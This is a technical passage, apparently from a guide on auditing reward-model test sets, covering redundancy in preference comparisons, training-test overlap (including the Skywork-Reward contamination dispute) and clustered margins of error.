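To verify exact alignment, the tester lists every combination of a situation $s$, a best action $a$ in it and a worse action $b$. Each combination gives a constraint $w'\cdot(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}) > 0$, where $w'$ is the robot's weights and $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ is the feature totals to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and behaving optimally from then on. If the robot's weights satisfy all these constraints, any behaviour that is best under the robot's reward is also best under the person's. The tester can check the constraints by reading the weights directly, by sampling rewards or expected totals, or by asking the robot which of two courses of action it prefers. In the last case, the tester must choose questions whose answers together imply all the constraints.

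The proof assumes that both rewards are linear in the same known features and that the robot is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are best under its own reward. The tester needs some assumption of this kind. A tester who can only watch a robot act can't be certain after any finite number of observations, because a robot that acts at random might happen to choose well every time.

Passing the test is sufficient for alignment, but robots that behave well can still fail it if it is built from arbitrary preferences. When the team generated questions at random for a simulated car, many compared two poor ways of driving. The resulting test was so strict that almost no reward function passed, even though a good driver never needs to rank bad options. Whether the order of poor answers matters for a language reward model depends on how developers use its scores.

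The guarantee is also narrower for an ordinary preference test set. If the features are right, a reward model that ranks every comparison correctly after the redundant ones are removed would also rank the removed ones correctly. It could still fail on prompts that depend on features the test set never varies.

### How few questions were enough

The clearest results come from small grid worlds, where a simulated robot moves between coloured cells. In one of these worlds, the robot gains 50 points at the goal, loses one point on each ordinary cell and loses 50 on water. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational robot there. They test whether it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells, and whether it prefers ordinary cells to water.

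In further grid worlds of various sizes, the team tried to tell aligned agents from misaligned ones with random reward functions. Tests built from preferences classified every agent correctly. In an alternative test, the team asked what the agent would do wherever a wrong choice would be especially harmful. This test needed more questions as the grid grew, although the reward function was no more complicated. Many of those situations mattered for the same reason, so choosing questions for their importance doesn't prevent redundancy.

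The driving experiment is closer to a preference test set. A simulated person compared pairs of trajectories, and the team built tests from 10, 25, 50 or 100 of its answers. They then checked whether each test predicted which reward functions would agree with the simulated person on a much larger pool, drawn from more than 1,000 questions. About half of the reward functions did, so guessing would be right about half the time. The best tests made no errors, and one of them kept only six of its original 100 questions. Using more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

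Before checking for implied questions, the team removed repeated questions and those on which the simulated person's preference was too weak. All three steps contributed to the 94% reduction, so it does not show that 94% of the questions followed from the other 6%.

In a pilot study with real human preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, the best accuracy was 72%. They decided which reward functions were truly aligned by looking at one optimal trajectory for each, a procedure they describe as unjustified. These limitations make the result weak evidence in either direction.

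### Choosing comparisons that add something

A builder can also try to choose informative comparisons from the start instead of removing redundant ones from a finished set. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend the same constraints to several environments for this purpose in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They aim to teach a reward function to a learner, which they contrast with the "machine testing" of *Value Alignment Verification*.

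They prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward uncertain. If a second environment lets features differ in a direction that the first doesn't, some wrong reward weights satisfy every constraint from the first but violate one from the second. The same reasoning applies to a preference test set. If the two answers in each comparison are equally polite, even a million comparisons can't show how much weight a reward model puts on politeness.

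Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, first lists every distinct constraint that the available feedback could supply. The feedback can be a comparison, a demonstration, a correction or an emergency stop, since each shows that one course of action is at least as good as another. The method then repeatedly picks the environment that offers the most uncovered constraints, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Within those environments, it picks pieces of feedback in the same way.

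Choosing the largest immediate gain is fast, but it doesn't always find the smallest selection. Suppose one source covers constraints 1, 2, 3 and 4, another covers 1, 2 and 5, and a third covers 3, 4 and 6. The method would start with the first source and then need the other two, although those two cover all six constraints by themselves.

Larian and colleagues tested the method on 50 grid worlds and 50 layouts of a maze with lava, keeping a fifth of each for the final evaluation. They measured regret, which is how much reward an agent loses by following the learned reward function instead of the true one. Regret on the unseen grid worlds was zero for every type of feedback, and on the unseen lava mazes it was close to zero. The same amount of randomly drawn feedback covered only a small fraction of the constraints and left higher regret. In the lava mazes, two randomly drawn trajectories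 rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most random comparisons gave no information about the feature with the largest weight.

Larian and colleagues remove repeated constraints from their list, but they don't describe removing implied ones. On the ten comparisons about correctness and politeness, the method as described would try to cover all ten directions. To adapt it to test sets, a test builder would have to run the linear programme first and then cover the two constraints that remain. The method also assumes an expert teacher who makes no mistakes, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

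### Applying this to language models

These experiments used grid worlds, mazes and simulated cars, so applying their results to language-model preference data is an extrapolation. Research on such data may have begun. Daniel Brown, the first author of *Value Alignment Verification*, lists among his publications *ConeCut: Scalable Removal of Preference Redundancy*, a 2025 paper with Purbid Bambroo and Ana Marasović for a workshop on socially responsible language modelling. That paper would be a good starting point for an auditor planning this kind of analysis.

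This method can be used on language reward models even though they aren't linear overall. According to *Value Alignment Verification*, the features can be as complicated as necessary, including ones a neural network has learned, as long as the last step is linear. Standard reward models meet this condition because their final layer multiplies the network's internal values by weights and adds up the results to get the score (*Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, 2026). An auditor can therefore use those internal values as the features.

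However, reward models usually have too many features for this analysis to be informative. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, more than the number of comparisons in RewardBench. When features outnumber comparisons, the feature differences are usually linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so the linear programme removes nothing. In the earlier example of 100 questions in ten wordings each, it would probably keep all 1,000 comparisons, although their effective sample size was only about 122. Finding no redundancy with this analysis is therefore very weak evidence that a test set has none.

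The auditor can reduce the number of features, either by compressing the internal values or by having people rate a few properties such as correctness, length and politeness. Both approaches make the result depend on the auditor's choices. Compressing to 20 features will make more comparisons look redundant than compressing to 200. Hand-picked features can hide real distinctions, since a wrong date and a program bug might lower the correctness rating by the same amount. It makes sense to repeat the analysis with several feature sets and trust only the redundancy that appears in most of them.

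A related problem is that each reward model has its own features. A comparison that follows from others for one model may not do so for a model with a different network, so no single reduced test set works for every model on a leaderboard. *Value Alignment Verification* replies that robots can learn to detect when their features fail to explain a person's choices and ask for more input, but this suits a robot in training better than a finished reward model. It also argues that a test based on approximate features may still be useful, and the main evidence for this is the pilot study with 72% accuracy. Chains of comparisons within a prompt avoid the problem, because transitivity holds for every model that gives each answer one number.

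### When the labels disagree

Human preferences can also contradict one another, even if each person is consistent, and then no weights satisfy every constraint. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A test set labeled by majority choice then contains a cycle, and a reward model can get at most two of the three comparisons right. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that models that judge pairs of answers directly can represent such preferences, while models that give each answer a single score can't.

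Contradictions also undermine the redundancy test. Suppose the first feature measures correctness and the second politeness, and two comparisons have the differences (1, 0) and (−1, 0), perhaps because two people disagreed about the same pair of answers. The linear programme can satisfy both constraints only by setting the weight on correctness to zero. A comparison with the difference (−5, 1) then seems to follow from (0, 1), although nobody has shown that a small gain in politeness is worth a large loss of correctness. A few contradictory labels can therefore make many unrelated comparisons look redundant. With thousands of features, however, some set of weights may satisfy even the mistaken labels and hide the contradiction.

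Linear programming can still find a good compromise when comparisons conflict. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses it to learn linear reward models from preferences that include cycles and gaps. Its algorithm violated two standard principles for combining people's preferences less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model. An auditor could fit such a model, set aside the comparisons it contradicts and look for redundancy among the rest, but this may discard a minority's views along with the mistakes.

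Another option is the filter in *Value Alignment Verification*, which drops questions on which the estimated difference in value is less than $\epsilon$, where a person's answer is least reliable. In the pilot study, raising $\epsilon$ to about 1.0 improved accuracy because the test wrongly failed fewer aligned reward functions. Above that value, the test passed too many misaligned ones.

### Do repeats reduce noise in the labels?

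Some redundancy is useful because repeated judgments can correct mistakes in the labels. If each judge independently picks the better answer 80% of the time, the majority of five judges picks it 94% of the time. Comparisons that follow from others can help in the same way. If the labels for A over B and B over C each have an 80% chance of being right, both are right only 64% of the time, so a separate judgment of A against C adds information about what people prefer.

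*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* analyses this benefit in a simplified setting, where each answer has a true reward and every pair of $K$ answers gets the same number of judgments. Estimating one reward per answer uses the judgments from all $K-1$ comparisons involving that answer, while estimating each pair separately uses only that pair's judgments. The upper bound on the error is larger for separate estimates by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of $K$. This result compares bounds rather than measured errors, and it assumes that people's preferences fit a single scale.

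But these benefits apply to the labels and don't make the reward model's results independent. If five people judge the same two answers, the reward model still gives each answer one score. The auditor can use all five judgments to decide the label and then count the comparison once. *Value Alignment Verification* does much the same. Its procedure for learning a person's preferences sometimes repeats a question because answers can be unreliable. The team uses all the replies to estimate the person's reward function but removes the repeats from the robot's test.

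The benefit also requires that each comparison be judged separately. If one labeler instead ranks nine answers and puts the worst one first, eight of the 36 resulting comparisons get the wrong label, and the other 28 don't help correct them.

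## Checking for overlap with training data

An auditor can find copies within a test set using only the test file. To check for overlap with the training data, the auditor also needs that data, which is often private. This overlap can raise accuracy in two ways, which need different checks.

Training data can inflate a reward model's test score in two ways. Suppose a test set has 200 comparisons, each between a working Python function and the same function with a planted bug. If 50 of these were also in the training data, the model may have memorized which version won. If none were, but the training data contain thousands of other functions with bugs planted by the same program, the model can learn what such bugs look like. It will then do well on all 200 comparisons, and perhaps much worse on the bugs that programmers make by accident. Removing shared comparisons corrects for memorization,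 but not for familiarity with planted bugs, which affects every comparison in the test.

### Prompts, answers and labelling rules

A test comparison and the training data can share a prompt, one or both answers, or the rule that decided which answer was better. Prompts can easily overlap because developers and test builders collect them from the same public sources. Shared answers are more serious because the reward model scores answers. If both answers appear in the training data with the same label, the model has trained on that exact comparison, but if the labels disagree, the overlap makes a wrong result more likely.

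Training and test sets can share a labelling rule without sharing any text. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes Skywork AI's training set of about 80,000 comparisons. Its 6,709 safety comparisons follow the same rule as RewardBench's, which is to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. A developer who wants reward models to follow that rule has no reason to object to its use in both sets.

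The case is different when the rule is one judge's taste, as with the GPT-4 labels in RewardBench's Chat Hard section. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared an NVIDIA reward model with the larger of Skywork's two models, which has 27 billion parameters. Skywork's model scored 91.4% on that section and NVIDIA's scored 85.7%. Skywork's model got only three more comparisons right than NVIDIA's on the 280 that people had labelled, but 23 more on the 176 that GPT-4 had labelled.

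Skywork's training data include 8,504 comparisons from a collection called OffsetBias, which GPT-4 also labelled. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model therefore learned to predict GPT-4's judgments. It may also have learned to spot polished answers that contain specific errors, which OffsetBias pairs with good answers. The 23 extra wins added about 1.3 points to its overall score, when the two models were 0.3 points apart. A search for text shared by the training and test data would not have found the reason for these wins.

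### The Skywork-Reward case

In October 2024, Skywork's larger model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test set. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic collection. Its makers gave the language model Llama 3.1 405B only the formatting that comes before a user's message, and the model wrote a plausible message and answers to it.

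A model can reproduce messages from its own training data. RewardBench takes some of its material from sources that reuse popular training sets such as Alpaca, and the RewardBench team suspects that Meta trained Llama on some of the same prompts. Liu and colleagues say the root cause is unclear.

The RewardBench team supplied a script that looks for shared sequences of 7 to 13 words. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own data and on two older collections that many developers use to train reward models.

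| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

The 5,000 prompts are from the training data, but the effect on a score depends on how many test prompts have a match. RewardBench had 673 such test prompts, or 23% of its comparisons if each prompt belongs to one comparison. The team deleted the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra, which removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 test prompts still had a match elsewhere in the data.

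Liu and colleagues then retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 or so pairs, and both scored higher. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one from 93.8 to 94.3. They report that every category except Chat improved, but their figures show that Chat fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and Chat Hard fell by 1.5 points for the larger one. Deleting every pair with a match, from all sources, gave almost the same results.

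The team points out that real contamination should have raised the first scores, not lowered them. They looked through the deleted prompts and saw no obvious difference from the rest. They hypothesize that many of the deleted pairs had labels that contradicted the preferences RewardBench measures, but they did not examine the answers to check this.

The retraining is good evidence that Skywork's high ranking did not depend on those 5,000 prompts. It is much weaker evidence that such overlap is harmless, because the overall score could rise even if scores on the matched test prompts fell. The cleaning removed the matches for 213 RewardBench prompts, about 7% of the test set. If memorization had raised the score on those prompts by 10 points, losing it would have lowered the overall score by 0.7 points, and an unrelated gain of 1.2 points would still have produced the rise of half a point.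 The paper doesn't give separate scores for the 213 prompts.

A gain of that size could plausibly have come from something other than removing the overlap. The retraining also changed the mix of training data, and Liu and colleagues report only one result per model. They also stopped the retraining early based on a small validation set, a step that may not have been part of the original recipe. A control model trained after deleting 5,000 random pairs from Magpie Ultra would have shown how much the score changes when the deleted pairs are unrelated to RewardBench.

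Other test sets give a rough idea. A later paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), lists scores for all four models on seven test sets, including JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to difficult questions.

| Test set | 8B, first version | 8B, retrained | 27B, first version | 27B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
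| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| PPE, human votes | 62.1 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| RMB | 69.2 | 66.6 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| RM-Bench | 71.8 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| JudgeBench | 62.0 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 66.5 |

On the six test sets other than RewardBench, the smaller model lost 1.3 points on average and the larger one gained 0.8. Individual scores changed by up to 7.1 points. Scores rose and fell enough on these sets that a half-point rise on RewardBench needs no special explanation.

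Cleaning the preference data also does not change the underlying language model. Skywork's smaller reward model starts from Llama 3.1 8B, so if Meta did train its Llama models on these prompts, the reward model may have been exposed to them before preference training. Both versions of the reward model would then have the same advantage, and comparing them could not reveal it.

### Can a reward model memorise a shared prompt?

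NVIDIA's training data had a smaller overlap. After Wang and colleagues submitted their paper, the RewardBench team told them that 42 of NVIDIA's roughly 10,000 prompts shared a seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt. Many of these matches were only stock openings, such as a request to act as a novelist. Wang and colleagues retrained one of their models without the 42 prompts, and its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Skywork's scores had instead risen by about the same amount.

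Wang and colleagues also argue that shared prompts could not have mattered much. Different language models wrote the answers in the two collections, so the reward model "cannot 'memorize' the reward of a response" that it has never seen. This is correct for the exact text of an answer, but a reward model can also learn which content is preferred. Suppose the training data includes a question about the capital of Australia, with an answer naming Canberra preferred over one naming Sydney. The test set contains the same question with two newly written answers, one for each city. The reward model has seen neither answer, but it has already learned from the training comparison to prefer Canberra. Much less would carry over if the shared prompt were a request for a poem.

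The retraining couldn't have detected an effect like this. The 42 prompts make up about 1.4% of RewardBench, so even a 20-point gain on them would have added only 0.3 points to the overall score.

The best direct evidence on memory comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They measured how much a reward model's result on a comparison depends on having trained on that same comparison. If $p_i$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct outcome of comparison $i$, its counterfactual memorisation is

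$$\text{CM}_i = \mathbb{E}[\,p_i \mid i \text{ in the training data}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_i \mid i \text{ held out}\,].$$

For example, a comparison has a value of 0.3 if its average probability is 0.9 when it is in the training data and 0.6 when it is not. To estimate the two averages, the team trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, with each comparison in 20 subsets and missing from five. They held out all of a person's comparisons together so that the reward model could not learn that person's tastes from the rest.

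They did this for two collections of conversations in which people chose between answers. PRISM has 57,900 comparisons from about 1,400 people, with answers from 21 language models. Community has 137,000 comparisons from about 770 people, and all the answers at each turn come from one model. In both, the reward model did better on most comparisons after training on them, but very large differences were rare.

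Memory helped most where people's preferences were strongest. The reward model did better on comparisons from its training data the more clearly the person had preferred one answer, but on held-out comparisons the strength of the preference made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues think the training loss explains this, because widening the score gap on an easy comparison is a safe way to reduce the loss. They consider this a waste of memory that would be more useful for subtle or controversial cases. The pattern is also awkward for test sets, because builders tend to keep comparisons with a clear winner, which may be the ones a reward model memorises most readily.

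The reward models also learned quirks of how each collection was put together. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two answers. The reward model favoured the style of models that people usually liked, and had to memorise the cases where those models lost. In Community, it appeared to memorise comparisons from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom the organisers had recruited in a separate, later round. In both collections, it learned that long, compliant answers tend to win. It applied that pattern to new comparisons and memorised the exceptions, such as refusals and very short answers that people had preferred.

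This supports Wang and colleagues' point that new answers from different language models offer some protection, because the reward model can't rely on having learned whose answers usually win. But it also weakens their argument, because the reward model often learns a general habit from the training data that works on answers it has never seen. The study can't show what happens when a familiar prompt comes with new answers, because holding out a person's comparisons removed the prompts and the answers together.

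Its estimates are also noisy because each comparison was held out only five times. The links to length or authorship are correlations. The main experiments used a one-billion-parameter language model, but a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Choosing a model by its test score

Developers can fit a reward model to a test set without training on it, by using test scores to choose which version to report. For each training run, Wang and colleagues took the three saved versions with the lowest validation loss and the final one, tested all four on RewardBench and reported the highest score. They also tried three learning rates. If they chose the learning rate by RewardBench score too, the published figure is the best of up to 12. If 12 equally good versions had scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best score would be about half a point above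 the average, which is more than the effect of removing the 42 prompts.

One of Wang and colleagues' models rates answers on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and combines the ratings into a single weighted score. The team chose the weights by a grid search on RewardBench, with values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which allows about four million combinations. The model still scored lower than one that used helpfulness alone. The team discloses this in an appendix, but many developers disclose less, so an auditor should ask how often a team consulted the test set and for which decisions.

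### Variants of test items

Word matching also misses paraphrased test items in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call these semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*. They looked for these duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers had already filtered out copies of test items. They searched all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the much larger pretraining data.

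Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. The fine-tuning data also contained exact copies of 70% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. PPE takes some of its coding comparisons from a version of MBPP, so many reward models were probably trained on variants of those problems as language models, before any preference training.

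Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by training Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half of a test's items, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related test. MuSR, one of the tests, requires multistep reasoning about short stories. The table shows the change in score from the original model, in percentage points.

| Training material | Half used in training | Other half | Related test |
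|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, most heavily altered duplicates | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |

The gain in the first row looks like memorization, since it is almost confined to the copied items. The gains in the two MuSR rows look like the result of practice, since Olmo 3 improved by about 22 points on stories it had never seen but hardly at all on detective puzzles from another source. An auditor who compared the two halves of MuSR would find no difference and might conclude that the training had no effect on the score, although both halves had risen by over 20 points. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP also improved scores on the related test, so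 some of the MBPP gain was probably real skill.

In a more realistic version, the team replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of half of MuSR. Three language models scored 13 to 17 points higher on that half, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, than when trained on clean data.

Such figures can't simply be subtracted from a reward model's score, because the study tested language models on solving problems, and ranking two finished answers is a different task. The effect was also uneven. Training on semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic and sometimes hurt performance, and training on text that was merely similar to the test items gave little or no improvement. Still, the study makes it less reassuring when a word search finds no overlap.

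### The dispute over Skywork-Reward-V2

That assurance matters for Skywork's second series of reward models because their scores are so high. The strongest of the eight, built on Llama 3.1 8B, beat every other open reward model on all seven test sets in the Skywork table above. It scored 96.0% on RM-Bench, about ten points more than the previous best, and 83.4% on JudgeBench, where its older counterparts scored 62% to 63%.

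Zhilin Wang, the first author of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, soon questioned these results in a blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025). Wang found gains of this size on all seven test sets hard to believe, partly because models that do well on one often don't do well on another. The JudgeBench result was the most surprising, because JudgeBench contains hard reasoning problems and this reward model scores an answer in a single step, without working through it. Skywork had not released the training data and had no plans to do so then. The first version of the paper also did not test whether the reward models helped to train better language models.

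Wang also noticed that the Llama-based model did much better than one based on Qwen3 8B, a newer language model, which might mean that Llama had already seen some of the test material. According to the post, the two models had the same preference data, and the Llama model led by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench. But those figures match the results for the strongest Llama model, which had extra training data. The Llama model trained on the same data as the Qwen model led by 10.2 and 6.6 points.

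Wang has a competing interest. *HelpSteer2-Preference* lists Wang as an NVIDIA researcher, and NVIDIA's and Skywork's reward models were competing for first place on RewardBench in October 2024. NVIDIA had also published its preference data, so distrust of closed data benefits the company. However, the post includes a test that anyone can repeat.

The test uses 154 JudgeBench comparisons about general knowledge. Each prompt is a multiple-choice question that ends with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in KKKKK. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still gave its chosen letter once, so a reward model that rated answers on their content should have scored about the same as before.

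| Skywork reward model | Original accuracy | After deletion | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, extra data | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B, first version | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned version | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

All five models lost accuracy, but the strongest lost more than twice as much as any other and then scored below a related model. Wang concludes that this model is more closely fitted to this part of JudgeBench, and that training on benchmark data could explain this but is unproven. The model might instead have learned the five-letter format from other questions written to the same template. The evidence is also fairly thin, since the drops for the two Llama-based V2 models differ by 14 comparisons.

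The table also contains evidence in Skywork's favor, since all three V2 models were still about 10 to 17 points ahead of the first series after the deletion. Reliance on the format may therefore explain why the strongest model beat its sibling here, but it doesn't explain most of the improvement from the first series to V2.

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models. They also trained their strongest model on some of the rejected comparisons, with the labels reversed. To prevent overlap, they deleted any training example that shared a 13-word sequence with the first message of a test prompt. This rule is looser than the seven-word rule in the earlier case, and it can't detect overlap when a question has fewer than 13 words.

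The current version of the paper also describes a stricter check, which looked for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words in the prompts and both answers. A language model then reviewed the new matches to set aside common phrases, and the team concluded that none was real contamination. The reviewing model's name includes the date July 2025, so this check probably came after Wang's post. The paper now also lists experiments that use the reward models to train language models. These address another of Wang's objections, though the team may not have had the post in mind.

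These additions make direct copying from the test sets less likely, but they don't rule out paraphrases or anything Llama learned before the preference training. The stricter check also relies on a language model to judge what counts as contamination. Liu and colleagues note that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar data. Low correlations between test sets in such a narrow group don't show that a model with far more varied data couldn't improve on all of them. On this evidence, the strongest model's JudgeBench score is probably inflated, but it's unclear whether the scores of the other models in the series are too.

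### Running the check

If the training data are available, the auditor can search them in the same way as the test set, comparing each test comparison with the training examples. Matching on short word sequences finds more overlap than matching on long ones, but it also flags more stock openings. The auditor should report how many test comparisons have a match and whether the matches include the answers as well as the prompts. Listing who or what labelled each part of both collections will show any judges they share, such as GPT-4.

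The search should also cover the underlying language model's training data where it is available. Most models' training data is unpublished, so even a reward-model developer who releases every preference comparison can usually rule out overlap with only part of the data.

If the training data are closed, the auditor can alter the test. Wang's method works for any feature of a test set that doesn't affect which answer is better, such as a fixed closing instruction or a particular order of answer options. The auditor can also reword the prompts and answers. A drop in accuracy means little by itself, because reward models with no known overlap also lose accuracy when the wording changes. The auditor should run the same alteration on several similar reward models and look for one that loses much more accuracy than the others.

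Comparing scores on matching and clean items needs the same precaution, because the matching items may be inherently easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easy CodeForces problems were more likely than hard ones to have a semantic duplicate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test comparisons match items in the audited model's training data, and a group of reference models has not trained on that material.

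| | 300 matching comparisons | 700 clean comparisons | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited reward model | 94% | 86% | 8 |
| Reference models, average | 88% | 84% | 4 |

The audited model scores 8 points higher on the matching comparisons than on the others, but the reference models' gap suggests that 4 of those points come from easier questions, which leaves only 4 as a sign of memorization. The margin of error on those 4 points is about 3.7, even if the comparisons are all independent and the reference models' gap is exact, so an effect of this size is only just detectable. The reference models also need checking for overlap, because Preference 700K matches more of RewardBench than Skywork's data ever did, and models trained on it would hide some of the effect.

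A developer can run a stronger test by retraining the reward model without the training data that matches test comparisons. This takes several runs with different random seeds, and control runs that leave out the same amount of unrelated data from the same source. Any effect shows more clearly in accuracy on the matching test comparisons than in the overall score, which also counts comparisons without matches.

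None of these checks can detect practice, because practice raises scores on clean items too. To detect it, the auditor needs new comparisons that test the same skill but come from other sources and use a different format, ideally written after the reward model's release. If the audited model leads the reference models on both parts of the old test set but not on the new comparisons, practice is the most likely explanation.

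## Correcting the score and reporting it

After finding the clusters and checking for training overlap, an auditor has to decide how much weight to give the copies. The same wins and losses can give different scores, and sometimes a different winner, depending on whether each comparison or each cluster counts once.

### What the score should estimate

Raw accuracy is the right target when requests repeat in the test set as often as they do in real use, as in the shop example. A mistake on the most common request affects more customers than a mistake on a rare one, so it should lower the score more.

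Deduplicated accuracy suits a test set whose builders did the repeating. It estimates how many distinct judgments the reward model gets right.

Medical trials provide good examples of both. Kahan and colleagues suggest counting each patient equally when a trial asks whether a hospital programme reduces deaths. If the trial asks whether a programme changes how doctors prescribe antibiotics, counting each doctor equally may also be of interest, since a doctor who sees many patients still has only one set of prescribing habits.

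The size of a cluster sometimes depends on what is being measured. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* mentions dental health research in which some teeth are missing. If people with bad teeth have fewer left, an average over teeth looks healthier than an average over people. RMB may have a similar problem, because it forms comparisons only from answers with different marks. A prompt whose answers vary widely in quality supplies more comparisons, and they are probably easier.

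If the auditor knows how often users ask about each topic, an average weighted by those frequencies may be better than either of the other two. Suppose returns make up 40% of the test set but only 10% of the shop's messages. The auditor can then calculate accuracy separately for returns and for everything else, and weight the two results by 10% and 90%.

The margin of error also depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for making such assumptions explicit in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy on the questions in the test from generalized accuracy on all questions like them. A standard reward model's benchmark accuracy is an exact count, so the margins below are all for generalized accuracy.

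It's best to choose the target before looking at any scores. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the average that favours a particular model.

### Four ways to handle the copies

**Deleting copies** means keeping one comparison from each cluster and scoring the remaining comparisons as usual. This works with any software and produces a test set that other people can reuse. If the copies are exact and have the same label, the only information lost is how often each question occurred.

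When a test set contains rewordings of the same question, the score depends on which version the auditor keeps. Suppose a test set has 100 questions in ten wordings each, and a reward model gets eight of the ten right for every question. Its deduplicated accuracy is 80%, but if the auditor keeps one wording of each question at random, that choice alone gives the score a standard deviation of four points. The auditor should therefore choose at random, before seeing any results.

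Deletion also rules out consistency checks like the one in *RMGAP*, which needs all three wordings of each prompt. A model can pick the best answer every time and still fail that check if its ranking of the other answers changes between wordings.

**Weight each comparison by one over its cluster size.** Each of ten copies gets a weight of 0.1 and a unique comparison gets a weight of 1. If comparison $i$ has outcome $s_i$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and belongs to a cluster of size $m_i$, the score is

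$$A_{\text{dedup}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i/m_i}{\sum_i 1/m_i}.$$

Weighting uses every wording, so the score doesn't depend on a choice of which one to keep. According to *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, this weighting is equivalent in large samples to an older procedure that takes more computation. But the file still has all its rows, and software that treats them as independent will give the wrong margin of error.

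**Averaging by cluster.** The auditor calculates the share of wins in each cluster, then averages those shares. The result is the same as with weighting, but each cluster now has one number, so the ordinary standard error applies if the clusters are independent. The auditor loses the detail within each cluster, such as which wordings caused the losses. The auditor also can't use tests that need a plain win or loss, because a cluster can score 0.7.

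Both methods can also waste information when outcomes for copies aren't closely correlated. Suppose the reward model is 75% accurate throughout the earlier set of 640 clusters, with no correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. The standard error is 1.4 points if each comparison counts once and 1.7 if each cluster counts once. A loose threshold that groups unrelated comparisons therefore makes the estimate less precise and changes what it measures.

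**Keeping every comparison and correcting only the margin of error** leaves the score comparable with published ones. This is the right choice if the repetition mirrors real use. If it doesn't, the corrected interval is wider but still centred on the wrong score.

### The clustered standard error

To correct the margin, Miller uses a formula from the social sciences:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i<j} e_{ci}\,e_{cj}}.$$

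Here SE is the ordinary standard error, $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $e_{ci}$ is the outcome of comparison $i$ in cluster $c$ minus the raw accuracy. The double sum includes each pair of different comparisons within a cluster once, and the factor of 2 is there because each pair appears twice in the variance of a sum. A pair adds a positive amount if it has two wins or two losses, and a negative amount if it has one of each. Dividing by $N^2$ converts the total into the variance of an average. The sum leaves out pairs from different clusters because the formula assumes that clusters are independent.

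The formula is easier to use in another form, which is the same apart from a tiny correction:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i e_{ci}\Big)^2}.$$

The auditor adds up the deviations in each cluster, squares each total and sums the squares. The table shows how much a cluster of ten contributes to this sum when overall accuracy is 80%.

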